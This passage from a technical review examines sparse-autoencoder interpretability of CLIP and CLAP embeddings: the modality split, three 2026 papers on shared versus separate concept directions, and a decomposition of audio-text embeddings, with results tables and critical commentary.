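| Average of six general datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
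| Right photo ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for a photo | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The claim that sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy holds only for classification, which is about as good as before. Retrieval is worse by 1.8 to 5.7 points. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a photo, while the captions in the retrieval test often mention several things. The sparse image encoder also has 14% more parameters because of its long projection, so Qin and colleagues can't say whether its gains come from sparsity or size.

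Clarity measures an atom's interpretability as the average cosine similarity, in OpenAI's CLIP, between the photos that activate it. Unlike the monosemanticity score, it gives weak and strong activations the same weight. On ImageNet, the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two published SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Between 85% and 88% of the sparse models' atoms were active for at least two of the photos, compared with 41% to 45% for the SAEs. The sparse models also scored higher than both SAEs on a second set of 800,000 web images. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the SAEs were trained on other CLIP models, and the one by Joseph and colleagues was trained on an inner layer of a smaller model.

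Even the sparser model averaged 344 active atoms per ImageNet photo, compared with 5 to 20 concepts in a SpLiCE code. But most of its atoms were active for both images and text, whereas most atoms in earlier SAEs for CLIP were active for only one. This was already true after 1% of the training.

Because the atoms are active for text too, Qin and colleagues could name them without comparing directions. They ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and listed the words that activated each atom most. For most atoms, these words matched the photos that activated the same atom. The "dog" atom was active for photos of dogs, logos with dogs and the written word "dog". Another atom was active for British money, buildings and food, and the words that activated it most were mainly names of British cities.

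Some atoms changed their meaning completely during training. One first represented "goatee", then "Ryan Gosling" and finally "David Beckham". Qin and colleagues do not determine whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise.

To test steering, they connected the sparser model to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked it to name the main subject of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. They set the atoms most active for the correct label to zero and raised those for a random other label. The answers moved away from the correct label and toward the new one. Changing more atoms, or raising them further, strengthened the effect but also produced more broken answers, identified by their abnormal length. Changing one or two atoms at a strength of 2 worked best.

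These results are for newly trained models, and the atoms don't carry over to the CLIP models already in use. Explaining OpenAI's CLIP or SigLIP still means choosing between SpLiCE's list of words and a dictionary that an SAE learns after the model is trained.

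## Whether a concept has the same direction in both modalities

Ordinary SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of photos and captions together tend to learn separate atoms for the same concept in each modality. For example, one atom is active for photos of dogs and another for captions about dogs, even though CLIP's training makes the embedding of a dog photo similar to that of the caption "a dog". Researchers call this the modality split.

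The split makes the codes hard to use across modalities. Suppose the code of a dog photo consists of atoms 812 and 40, and the code of its caption consists of atom 5,077. The codes share no atoms, so their dot product is 0, the same as for the photo and a caption about trains. Someone who finds the "dog" atom by reading captions and then increases it in a photo's code is changing an atom that the SAE rarely uses for photos.

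In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another image-text model. Most atoms were active mainly for one modality. When they retrained the SAEs with different starting values or different data, the frequently active atoms stayed nearly the same, while the rare and specific ones changed drastically. Many one-modality atoms were almost at right angles to the directions that separate photos from captions, so they seemed to represent the content of a photo or caption, and not just which of the two it was.

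That raises the question of how the photo atom for "dog" and the text atom for "dog" are related. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score for each pair of atoms. If $z_i$ is the strength of atom *i* for a photo and $w_j$ the strength of atom *j* for its caption, the score is

$$
B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[z_i\,w_j]\;\,d_i\cdot d_j
$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the atoms' directions and the average runs over matching pairs. The score is high if the two atoms are often active together and also point in similar directions. Apart from the SAE's offset vectors, the scores of all pairs of atoms add up to the average similarity between a rebuilt photo embedding and its rebuilt caption embedding. The scores therefore show which atoms produce the similarity, and some of the largest came from pairs of one-modality atoms.

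Three papers from 2026 try to explain why the SAE needs two atoms, and they reach different conclusions about CLIP itself.

### Training the SAE on pairs

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the split at least partly to how people train SAEs. They prove that if a completely split dictionary can rebuild a set of photos and captions, then another dictionary exists in which the two codes of every pair overlap. They do this by changing one caption's code at a time. A photo and its caption have a positive cosine similarity, so at least one of the photo's atoms must have a positive dot product with one of the caption's atoms. Suppose these atoms are (1, 0) for the photo and (0.6, 0.8) for the caption. If the atom (0, 1) is added to the dictionary, the caption's atom can be written as 0.6 times the photo's atom plus 0.8 times the new one. The rebuilt caption is unchanged, but both codes now contain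 the photo's atom.

This construction can add one atom for every pair. Kaushik and colleagues trained on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, so the dictionary could have about three million atoms. Their SAEs have 8,192. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists. The overlap it guarantees can also be tiny. If both codes have 32 equally strong atoms and the embeddings have a similarity of 0.3, the guaranteed dot product of the codes is 0.3/32², or about 0.0003.

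The proof also requires only that the two embeddings have positive similarity, whatever the photo and caption mean. In CLIP, even randomly paired photos and captions have positive similarity on average, so the same steps would show that a beach photo and a caption about a train share an atom.

The experiments are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues feed the SAE matching pairs and add a group-sparse penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

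$$
\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k}\sqrt{z_k^2+w_k^2}
$$

Here *x* and *y* are the embeddings of a photo and its caption, and *z* and *w* are their codes. If the photo activates one atom with strength 1 and the caption activates another with strength 1, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same atom with strength 1, the sum is √2 ≈ 1.41, so sharing an atom lowers the loss. Photos and captions use the same atoms, but each modality has its own offset vector instead of the single $b_0$, so no atoms are needed to represent a constant difference between the two modalities.

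They also mask a random fifth of the atoms for each pair before the TopK step. The mask is the same for the photo and the caption, so both codes can only use atoms from the same remaining set. Masking also reduces the number of dead atoms.

Kaushik and colleagues measured how well image codes match text codes by using them to classify photos. They compared each photo's code with the codes of the class sentences, using a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 32 active atoms.

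| Zero-shot accuracy using | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of an ordinary TopK SAE | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Codes with the group-sparse penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Codes with the penalty and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| The full CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The ordinary SAE's dictionary isn't completely split, because then all the similarities would be zero and it couldn't have reached 30.3% on ImageNet. The new method recovers most of the lost accuracy on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, but less than a fifth of it on ImageNet. Part of the remaining loss comes from the short codes. With 64 active atoms and a weaker penalty and mask, ImageNet accuracy reached 43.6%.

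Counting the atoms active for both modalities makes the improvement look larger. For SigLIP 2, the number rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%. An atom counts as shared if it is active at least once for each modality, even if it is active for a thousand photos and a single caption.

Shared atoms are also easier to name, because the names come from the nearest text embeddings. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blonde hair in photos of faces and listed the atoms that contributed most to a positive answer. With their method, the names included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which points to the known link between hair colour and gender in this dataset. With an ordinary SAE, the names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron".

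### The same method on music

Kaushik and colleagues also trained their SAEs on a version of LAION-CLAP adapted to music, using pairs of 30-second clips and captions. They believe nobody had applied SAEs to a joint audio-text space before. The last column of the table shows the mean reciprocal rank when the system ranks music clips for a given caption. This is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right clip, so a caption whose right clip comes tenth scores 0.1.

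| Using | Genre (GTZAN) | Instrument (NSynth) | Finding a clip (FMACaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of an ordinary TopK SAE | 37.6% | 26.5% | 0.023 |
| Codes with the group-sparse penalty | 70.5% | 30.3% | 0.050 |
| Codes with the penalty and masking | 67.2% | 35.4% | 0.061 |
| The full CLAP embeddings | 71.0% | 33.9% | 0.075 |

The codes lose much less performance here than with CLIP. With 32 numbers in place of 512, they nearly match the full embeddings on genres and slightly beat them on instruments. Masking helped on two tasks but lowered the genre score. Some of the difference from ImageNet may be due to the easier task, since choosing among ten genres requires fewer distinctions than choosing among 1,000 classes. The tests cover only music, so they don't show whether barking and sirens would also get shared atoms.

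In one steering example, the group increased the weight of an atom named "violin" in the code of the prompt "A peaceful song". The top search result changed from a recording without a violin to one with a violin in the background. With a stronger edit, it changed to one in which the violin is the main instrument. These results fit the label, but they would probably also occur without a shared atom, because the atom's nearest text embedding is that of "violin", so adding it to a prompt is much like adding the word.

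### Equal energy in photos and captions

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. They define an atom's energy as its average squared strength. The Iso-Energy assumption is that a truly shared atom has the same energy in both modalities:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\text{photos}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}\big[z_k^2\big]
$$

If a "dog" atom is active with strength 0.5 for a tenth of the photos, its energy in photos is 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.025. If the captions mention only half of the dogs, its energy in captions is 0.0125, and the assumption of equal energy fails even though the concept is the same. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow for such differences by calling an atom shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from photos, so its energy can be up to 19 times as high in one modality as in the other. They report that most atoms lie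 close to 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the exact threshold less important.

The training objective also includes a small reward for high cosine similarity between the codes of matching pairs. This is more demanding than the assumption of equal energies. If the two codes are equal for every pair, their energies are equal too, but an atom could have equal energies while being active for unrelated photos and captions.

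Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks the atom that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left, here 20 times. In the earlier park example, it would pick "park", and subtracting that atom would leave nothing to explain.

They first tested the reward on artificial data with a known answer. In one dataset, each shared concept had almost the same direction in both modalities. An ordinary SAE still learned spurious one-modality atoms, and its activation patterns had an average similarity of only 0.29 to the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the SAE trained with the reward. In the other dataset, each concept had clearly different directions in the two modalities, and the two SAEs did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81), so at this weight the reward didn't create shared atoms where there were none. The first dataset also shows that an SAE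 can split a concept by modality even when its two directions are almost identical, so finding two "dog" atoms doesn't prove that CLIP has two "dog" directions.

The group then trained SAEs on a million pairs from LAION's web data for each of six models. To find out which atoms produce the similarity of matching pairs, they divided the total bridge score for pairs of atoms in which at least one is shared by the total for pairs in which neither is. With the reward, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for CLIP ViT-B/32. For the other five models it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, much less than the "more than an order of magnitude" that the paper claims across models.

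The ratio also depends on the type of SAE. Without the reward, matching pursuit had the lowest ratio of the five types compared on CLIP, and an ordinary TopK SAE reached 1.98. With a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active atoms, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE reached 2.71 and the SAE with the reward reached 2.69. So shared atoms can account for most of the alignment without any training on pairs, given a large dictionary and a suitable architecture.

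A few of the one-modality atoms have very high energy, and those of the same modality point in almost the same direction (the average cosine similarity among the text-only ones is 0.96). No two of them are active for the same input, and nearly every caption uses exactly one. They are variations on one constant offset, which Kaushik and colleagues' SAE would capture in its two offset vectors. The other one-modality atoms are weaker and often concern the form of the input, such as badly cropped images or captions that list famous names.

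### Removing the one-modality atoms

If shared atoms carry the alignment and one-modality atoms carry the gap, deleting the one-modality atoms should close the gap and leave the matching intact. Dhimoïla and colleagues set these atoms to zero in every code and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION pairs, the distance between the mean photo and mean caption embeddings fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to produce the other, fell by about a third on average over the six models. The claim that one-modality atoms "fully explain the modality gap" therefore fits the means better than the full distributions, although two finite samples from the same distribution also have a Wasserstein distance above zero.

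The abstract also says that removing the one-modality atoms doesn't harm performance. The appendix gives the results for each model. In the table, the first figure is for embeddings rebuilt from all atoms, and the second is for embeddings rebuilt without the one-modality atoms. The LAION and MSCOCO columns give the share of queries whose correct match ranked first among 256 candidates.

| Model | LAION pairs | MSCOCO pairs | ImageNet zero-shot |
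|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% | 35.0% → 34.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% | 47.2% → 47.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% | 40.0% → 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% | 50.4% → 52.4% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% | 46.6% → 48.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% | 44.8% → 46.0% |

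OpenCLIP is an openly trained version of CLIP. Removing atoms hardly changed classification. Retrieval on LAION fell little or not at all for the larger models, but it fell by 12 points for CLIP ViT-B/32. On MSCOCO, whose photos and captions the SAEs had not seen in training, retrieval fell by 3 to 10 points for all six models. In all these cases, subtracting each modality's mean from the rebuilt embeddings gave better retrieval than removing atoms, though it left the two distributions further apart.

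These comparisons also use rebuilt embeddings, which are much worse than the originals. In the same tests, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings classified 60% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 35% for the rebuilt ones. The table would therefore not show any effect of the removal on details that the SAE had already lost.

The paper also gives a condition under which removal can't change a ranking. Split a photo's embedding into a modality part $\omega$ and a content part $\gamma$. Its scores for captions *i* and *j* differ by

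$$
\gamma\cdot(t_i-t_j)+\omega\cdot(t_i-t_j)
$$

If the second term is zero for every caption, deleting $\omega$ leaves the captions in the same order, as a constant offset does. Otherwise, the deletion can change the answer, as in the frog photo example. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the second term should be close to zero because the photo-only part is almost at right angles to the text-only part. That conclusion also requires the photo-only part to be at right angles to the differences in the captions' shared content. The 12 points that CLIP ViT-B/32 lost suggest that some of its one-modality atoms don't meet this condition.

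The shared atoms can also be used in embedding arithmetic. To search for a sapphire, one can add the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo. The sum mixes photo-only and text-only parts and doesn't look like the embedding of any real photo. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore added only the text's shared atoms. A simple classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the queries from real photo embeddings then fell from 86–99% to 61–77%, where 50% is chance. Search results improved in all six models, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points.

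### Two directions for one concept

Both of these methods use the same direction for a concept in photos and in captions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question this in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE only on photo embeddings and another only on caption embeddings. They then matched photo atoms with text atoms that tend to be active for the same photo-caption pairs, and measured the angle between the matched atoms.

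One photo atom and one text atom both represented baseball, and their activations had a correlation of 0.67. Their cosine distance, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. Two atoms for "policeman" were 0.50 apart, or 60 degrees. The group repeated the measurement on MSCOCO with CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP. Pairs with a higher correlation tended to lie closer together, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more were typically some distance apart.

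A distance of 0.42 is hard to interpret on its own, because SAE dictionaries also vary with random initialization. The main experiments don't include the natural baseline, the distance between matching "baseball" atoms in two SAEs trained on the same photos. If that distance were also around 0.4, the result would reflect how SAEs learn rather than a difference between photos and text. Correlated atoms may also differ somewhat in meaning. For example, a photo atom for baseball may include the grass and uniforms, which captions often leave out.

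Lee and colleagues offer a possible cause. A concept contributes to the similarity of matching pairs in proportion to its average squared strength when active, so training should push common concepts to align more strongly than rare ones. The distance between a concept's two directions should therefore shrink as the concept becomes more frequent.

They also prove that any gap between matching embeddings implies that at least one concept has two directions. The proof assumes that a photo and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, so only the directions can differ between the two embeddings. In real data, a constant offset or a caption that leaves out something in the photo, such as the grass, would also produce a gap, so the theorem can't show that the directions differ in CLIP.

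### What one shared atom costs

If the directions do differ, a shared atom can't represent both exactly. Suppose the photo direction is (1, 0) and the text direction is (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The best single atom lies halfway, at (0.87, 0.5). The SAE gives the photo's concept a strength of 0.87 on that atom and rebuilds it as (0.75, 0.43). The squared error is 0.25² + 0.43² = 0.25, a quarter of the energy, and the loss for the text is the same. For a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the share lost is

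$$
\frac{1-\rho}{2}
$$

For the two baseball atoms, it would be 21%. An SAE with enough atoms can avoid this loss by giving each direction its own atom, and Lee and colleagues prove that training on reconstruction alone favours this when few concepts are active at once. If the SAE has too few atoms, training favours merging directions that are close together, whether or not they have the same meaning.

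Adding a penalty or reward that encourages matching codes changes the best solution. For a single concept, Lee and colleagues calculate the weight at which one atom halfway between the two modalities' directions becomes better than two atoms that match them exactly. With a strength of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, this weight is about 0.65 for the group-sparse penalty and 0.67 for the Iso-Energy reward. When the group-sparse penalty's weight is above 1.22, the best solution is to switch the concept off.

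These thresholds don't mean that the earlier SAEs merged different directions. Kaushik and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, and the threshold for their penalty shrinks in proportion to the concept's strength. If an embedding of length 1 consists of 32 equally strong atoms at right angles, each has a strength of 0.18 and the threshold is 0.11. By this rough estimate, their penalty was too weak to merge directions as far apart as the baseball atoms. The estimate doesn't account for the thousands of concepts that compete for a limited number of atoms in the real SAEs.

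### Matching the atoms afterwards

Lee and colleagues avoid the compromise by keeping the two SAEs separate and pairing their atoms after training. They calculate the correlation between every photo atom and every text atom over the training pairs, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose photo atom 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with text atom A and 0.5 with B, while photo atom 2 has 0.5 with A and 0.1 with B. Taking the highest correlation first would pair 1 with A and leave 2 with B, for a total of 0.7. The algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.0. This only renumbers the text atoms, so every direction stays the same.

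They compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 with the same total number of parameters, so each of the two separate SAEs had half as many atoms as a shared one. The error is the squared difference between the MSCOCO embeddings and their reconstructions. Recall@1 again counts correct matches ranked first, but is computed from the codes.

| Method | Error | Photo to caption, Recall@1 | Caption to photo, Recall@1 | ImageNet zero-shot |
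|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards gives more than twice the recall of the best shared SAE. On ImageNet, the group-sparse penalty is slightly better. The Iso-Energy reward did no better than an ordinary SAE, but its results varied a lot between runs. Lee and colleagues also applied it to a different kind of SAE from the matching pursuit version that Dhimoïla and colleagues used.

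The errors only partly fit the trade-off. The group-sparse penalty did raise the error, from 0.090 to 0.105, but this increase is far smaller than the quarter of the energy that the worked example predicts for an SAE that merges all its concepts at a cosine similarity of 0.5. The ordinary shared SAE did almost exactly as well as the two separate ones.

The gain in recall also doesn't show that the directions differ. Applying the same random rotation to all of CLIP's text embeddings would destroy their alignment with the photos. But the text SAE could rotate its atoms in the same way, which would leave every code unchanged, along with the correlations, the pairing and the 16.0%. The method uses the pairs in the training data to match atoms, so it would work just as well with two encoders that had never shared a space. Its success shows that photo atoms and text atoms correspond, but not whether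 they have the same direction.

The steering test depends on the directions themselves. For each of the 80 object categories in MSCOCO, Lee and colleagues found the text atom that best separated captions mentioning the object from other captions. They then added the matching photo atom's direction to the embeddings of 100 photos without the object and checked which photos were most similar to the edited embeddings. This retrieved photos with the object more reliably than adding shared atoms did, so atoms trained only on photos are better for editing photo embeddings. Repeating the test with the text atom's own direction would show how much of the advantage comes from the angle between the text and photo directions.

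### Where the three accounts conflict

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Dhimoïla and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | One, with an offset for each modality | One | Two, paired afterwards |
| Kind of SAE | TopK, 32 active atoms | Matching pursuit, 20 active atoms | TopK |
| Main training data | CC3M, or music with captions | LAION pairs | CC3M |
| Main test of alignment | Classification from the codes | Retrieval from rebuilt embeddings, with atoms removed | Retrieval from the codes |
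| Explanation of the split | Training on reconstruction alone | Too little constraint on the dictionary | Different directions in the two modalities |

The retrieval scores of Dhimoïla and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues are not comparable, because one set compares rebuilt embeddings and the other compares codes. Two rebuilt embeddings can be similar even when their codes share no atoms and so are not similar.

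All three groups find that the atoms of an SAE trained only to rebuild embeddings tend to split by modality, and that information from matching pairs can reduce the split. Dhimoïla and colleagues contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues on whether one-modality atoms help to align photos with captions, but each group may be right about its own dictionaries. Removing one-modality atoms from the ordinary SAE for CLIP ViT-B/32 lowered recall on LAION by 22 points, compared with 12 or 13 for the SAE trained with the reward, so the ordinary SAE's one-modality atoms held information about matches.

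Whether a concept has one direction or two is partly a matter of description. The baseball atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.58. One can place them at

$$
d_{\text{photo}}=(0.76,\;0.65,\;0),\qquad d_{\text{text}}=(0.76,\;0,\;0.65)
$$

The first coordinate is a shared baseball direction, and the other two are remainders, one specific to photos and the other to text. Two single-modality atoms then fit the embeddings exactly, and so does a shared atom plus a remainder for each modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues used this equivalence to build their artificial data, and Kaushik and colleagues used it in their proof. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two descriptions.

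The two descriptions need different numbers of atoms. For 1,000 concepts, two directions per concept take 2,000 atoms. The shared description takes 1,002 if the remainders are the same for all concepts, because one photo atom and one text atom cover them, and 3,000 if every concept has its own remainders. The nearly parallel high-energy atoms found by Dhimoïla and colleagues suggest a large common remainder. But the SAEs of Lee and colleagues have learned offsets that can absorb a constant difference, and the baseball atoms were still 0.42 apart. If that distance isn't an artefact of SAE training, at least some of the remainder is specific to the concept or varies between inputs. Sparse CLIP's mostly shared atoms show that a model can learn one direction per concept when sparsity is part of its training, but they don't show what OpenAI's CLIP learned without it.

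A test without an SAE would avoid the arbitrary choice of dictionary. MSCOCO has captions and human labels for the objects in each photo. For "bus", one could take the average embedding of photos with a bus minus the average for photos without one, do the same for captions that do and don't mention a bus, and compare the two directions. The two groups of photos would have to match in their other objects, because photos of buses often show streets and cars too. Calculating the photo direction separately on two halves of the photos would show how similar two directions are when they differ only through sampling noise.

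If the photo direction and the text direction are as similar as the two halves are, the concept has one direction, and the distances that Lee and colleagues found come from their SAEs. If they are less similar, the next step is to compare the remainders across the 80 categories. Remainders that all point the same way would support the picture of shared atoms plus a modality offset. If they instead differ for "bus", "dog" and "frisbee", the concepts themselves would have separate directions in photos and text. One could then test the frequency account by checking whether common objects have smaller remainders.

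## What CLAP embeddings contain

Most of the experiments so far used photos. Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, call the interpretability of audio embeddings understudied compared with that of image and text embeddings. Some of the work on sound is about models other than CLAP. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs for the internal vectors of audio generators. The atoms of these SAEs map to pitch, loudness and timbre. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) describes a search in music models for concepts that turn into one another when the music moves up or down in pitch, such as C major and C sharp major chords.

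A sound embedding has to represent different things from an image embedding. In a photo, a dog and a car usually cover different patches. In a recording, a bark and an engine add up to a single wave and can share the same cells of the spectrogram. Each source also has a pitch, a loudness and a timbre, which is what makes a violin and a flute sound different when they play the same note equally loudly. The room adds its echo. A caption such as "a dog barks near a busy road" names the sources and leaves out almost everything else. (The order of the sounds is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

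### Paired directions for captions and recordings

In *COMET*, Zhu and colleagues use paired captions and recordings to look for a direction among the caption embeddings and a direction among the recording embeddings whose values rise and fall together across the pairs. SpLiCE instead starts from a list of words, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct the embeddings.

Suppose four recordings have the values 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.5 along an audio direction for traffic, and their captions have 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.4 along a text direction for traffic. Multiplying each recording's value by its caption's value and adding the products gives 0.52. Microphone hiss may vary more between the recordings, but if the captions never mention it, the same sum is about 0, as with the grain in photos.

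To find the pairs with the largest sums, Zhu and colleagues subtract each modality's mean, build the covariance table of the caption embeddings $t_i$ and the recording embeddings $x_i$, and apply a singular value decomposition:

$$
M=\sum_{i}(t_i-\bar t)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top}=\sum_{j=1}^{1024}c_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}
$$

This is the decomposition from Nakada and colleagues' low-rank theory, with text directions $u_j$, their audio partners $v_j$ and strengths $c_j$, but applied to the output of a trained model and not to the input features. All the text directions are at right angles to one another, and so are all the audio directions. Each embedding is then its modality's mean plus a sum over the directions:

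$$
t_i=\bar t+\sum_j p_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad x_i=\bar x+\sum_j q_{ij}\,v_j
$$

Their main test model is a CLAP model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. Its training data excluded anything that overlaps with Clotho or AudioCaps, the two captioned datasets used in the tests. They computed the directions on 19,195 audio-caption pairs from Clotho (3,839 recordings with five captions each).

The decomposition has three parts. The first is the offset between the two means, which are 0.488 apart, compared with 0.82 for CLIP on MSCOCO. The second is a "head" of about 100 pairs of directions, over which the strengths $c_j$ fall almost to zero. The directions $u_j$ and $v_j$ are similar only in the head. The third part is a "tail" of the remaining 924 pairs, which show almost no connection between the modalities.

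Caption embeddings have an average length of 0.845 after the mean is subtracted, with 0.770 in the head and 0.344 in the tail. Lengths combine as squares, so the tail holds about 17% of the squared length for captions and about 13% for recordings.

The cut at 100 is approximate, since the correlation between the paired values drops to about 0.23 before the hundredth pair and then declines slowly to 0. Three other CLAP models also had heads of roughly 100 pairs, on both Clotho and AudioCaps. But the analysis can only find kinds of variation present in the few thousand recordings it uses, so the number may depend on these datasets of everyday sounds as much as on CLAP.

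### Where the similarity comes from

Leaving aside the terms that involve the means, the dot product of a caption and a recording splits into two sums:

$$
\sum_j p_{ij}\,q_{ij}\,(u_j\cdot v_j)\;+\;\sum_{k\neq l}p_{ik}\,q_{il}\,(u_k\cdot v_l)
$$

The left sum pairs each text direction with its matching audio direction, for example traffic in the caption with traffic in the recording. The right sum contains the cross terms, such as traffic in the caption with speech in the recording. Zhu and colleagues computed the directions on Clotho's training set and measured both sums on its test set. The table gives the average absolute size of each.

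| Contribution to the similarity | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired directions, all 1,024 | 0.1937 | 0.0445 |
| Paired directions, first 100 | 0.1931 | 0.0445 |
| Cross terms | 0.0326 | 0.0226 |

Nearly all of the paired contribution comes from the first 100 directions, and it is more than four times as large for matching pairs as for mismatched ones. The cross terms differ little between the two. Part of this follows from the method, because the decomposition forces each cross term to average zero over the pairs used to compute it. But the table measures individual new pairs, and the decomposition doesn't force their cross terms to be small.

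To see what the directions mean, the group listed the Clotho captions with the highest values on some of them. The top captions describe traffic with birdsong for the first direction, people talking (often near vehicles) for the second, and running engines for the third. Those for the 31st describe falling coins and percussion. Those for the 41st describe sirens, a machine that gets louder and quieter, and, in one caption, explosions.

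These are not concept directions in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis. With only a hundred directions at right angles, not every sound can have its own, so sounds that often occur together, such as birds and traffic, share one. The examples also leave out the strongly negative end of each direction. The names are Zhu and colleagues' interpretation of the top captions.

### Searching with 100 numbers

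If only the head matters for similarity, search should work without the rest. Zhu and colleagues represented each caption by its first 100 values $p_{ij}$ and each recording by its first 100 values $q_{ij}$, scaled both vectors to unit length and compared them directly. Each cell shows the share of queries with a correct answer in the top 1 or top 10 results, first with the original 1,024 numbers and then with 100.

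| Search | First result | First ten results |
|---|---|---|
| Clotho, finding the recording | 17.4% → 17.3% | 52.2% → 54.1% |
| Clotho, finding a caption | 21.9% → 22.0% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| AudioCaps, finding the recording | 28.4% → 29.0% | 75.6% → 76.7% |
| AudioCaps, finding a caption | 40.7% → 36.9% | 80.2% → 80.8% |
| AudioCaps with Clotho's directions, finding the recording | 28.4% → 27.6% | 75.6% → 73.3% |
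| AudioCaps with Clotho's directions, finding a caption | 40.7% → 35.0% | 80.2% → 76.0% |

Dropping nine tenths of the numbers in each embedding reduces performance surprisingly little, but the paper's claim of "comparable or even better" performance is overstated. On AudioCaps, the correct caption ranks first 3.8 percentage points less often. With directions from the other dataset, all four scores fall, by up to 5.6 points, so some of the information that matters for AudioCaps lies outside Clotho's first 100 directions.

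Results for the three other CLAP models cover only the search for recordings. One model ranked the right recording in the top ten for 46.4% of Clotho queries, up from 40.8%. Another did so for 79.5% of AudioCaps queries, down from 82.5%.

The comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) is not informative. PCA finds the directions of greatest variation in each modality separately, so its tenth audio direction does not correspond to its tenth text direction. This is why it scored 0.06% on the first search in the table. Lee and colleagues' unmatched SAEs failed for the same reason.

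### Why captioning suffers more than search

The tail hardly affects search, because search compares embeddings by their dot product. A direction where a recording has a large value but captions have none adds zero to the dot product. The tail can still affect a network that takes the whole embedding as input.

One example is the zero-shot captioning program from the opening section, which trains on text embeddings and then receives audio embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used a small Transformer for this and scored its captions with CIDEr, where a higher score means more overlap with human captions and rare phrases count for more.

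| What the captioning program receives | Clotho | AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Audio embeddings, unchanged | 26.6 | 34.4 |
| Audio embeddings shifted by the difference between the means | 30.8 | 46.8 |
| The text embedding most similar to the recording | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| A weighted average of similar text embeddings | 42.3 | 65.1 |
| The first 100 paired values | 41.8 | 64.1 |
| Embeddings rebuilt from these 100 values, each in its own modality's directions | 36.0 | 49.7 |
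| Audio embeddings, after training on recordings as well | 41.1 | 63.0 |

Shifting the means gives 28% of the improvement that the 100 paired values give on Clotho, and 42% on AudioCaps. With a second CLAP model, the shares are 48% and 41%. The offset between the means is therefore part of the gap in CLAP, but correcting it recovers less than half of the loss that the paired values recover.

The last row is for the same small program trained on recordings, and the zero-shot versions match or slightly beat it. Its scores aren't an upper limit for captioning in general. DRCap, which has a much larger language model and a store of example captions, scored 43.8 on Clotho and 70.5 on AudioCaps with the second CLAP model, compared with 41.6 and 69.2 for the 100 values.

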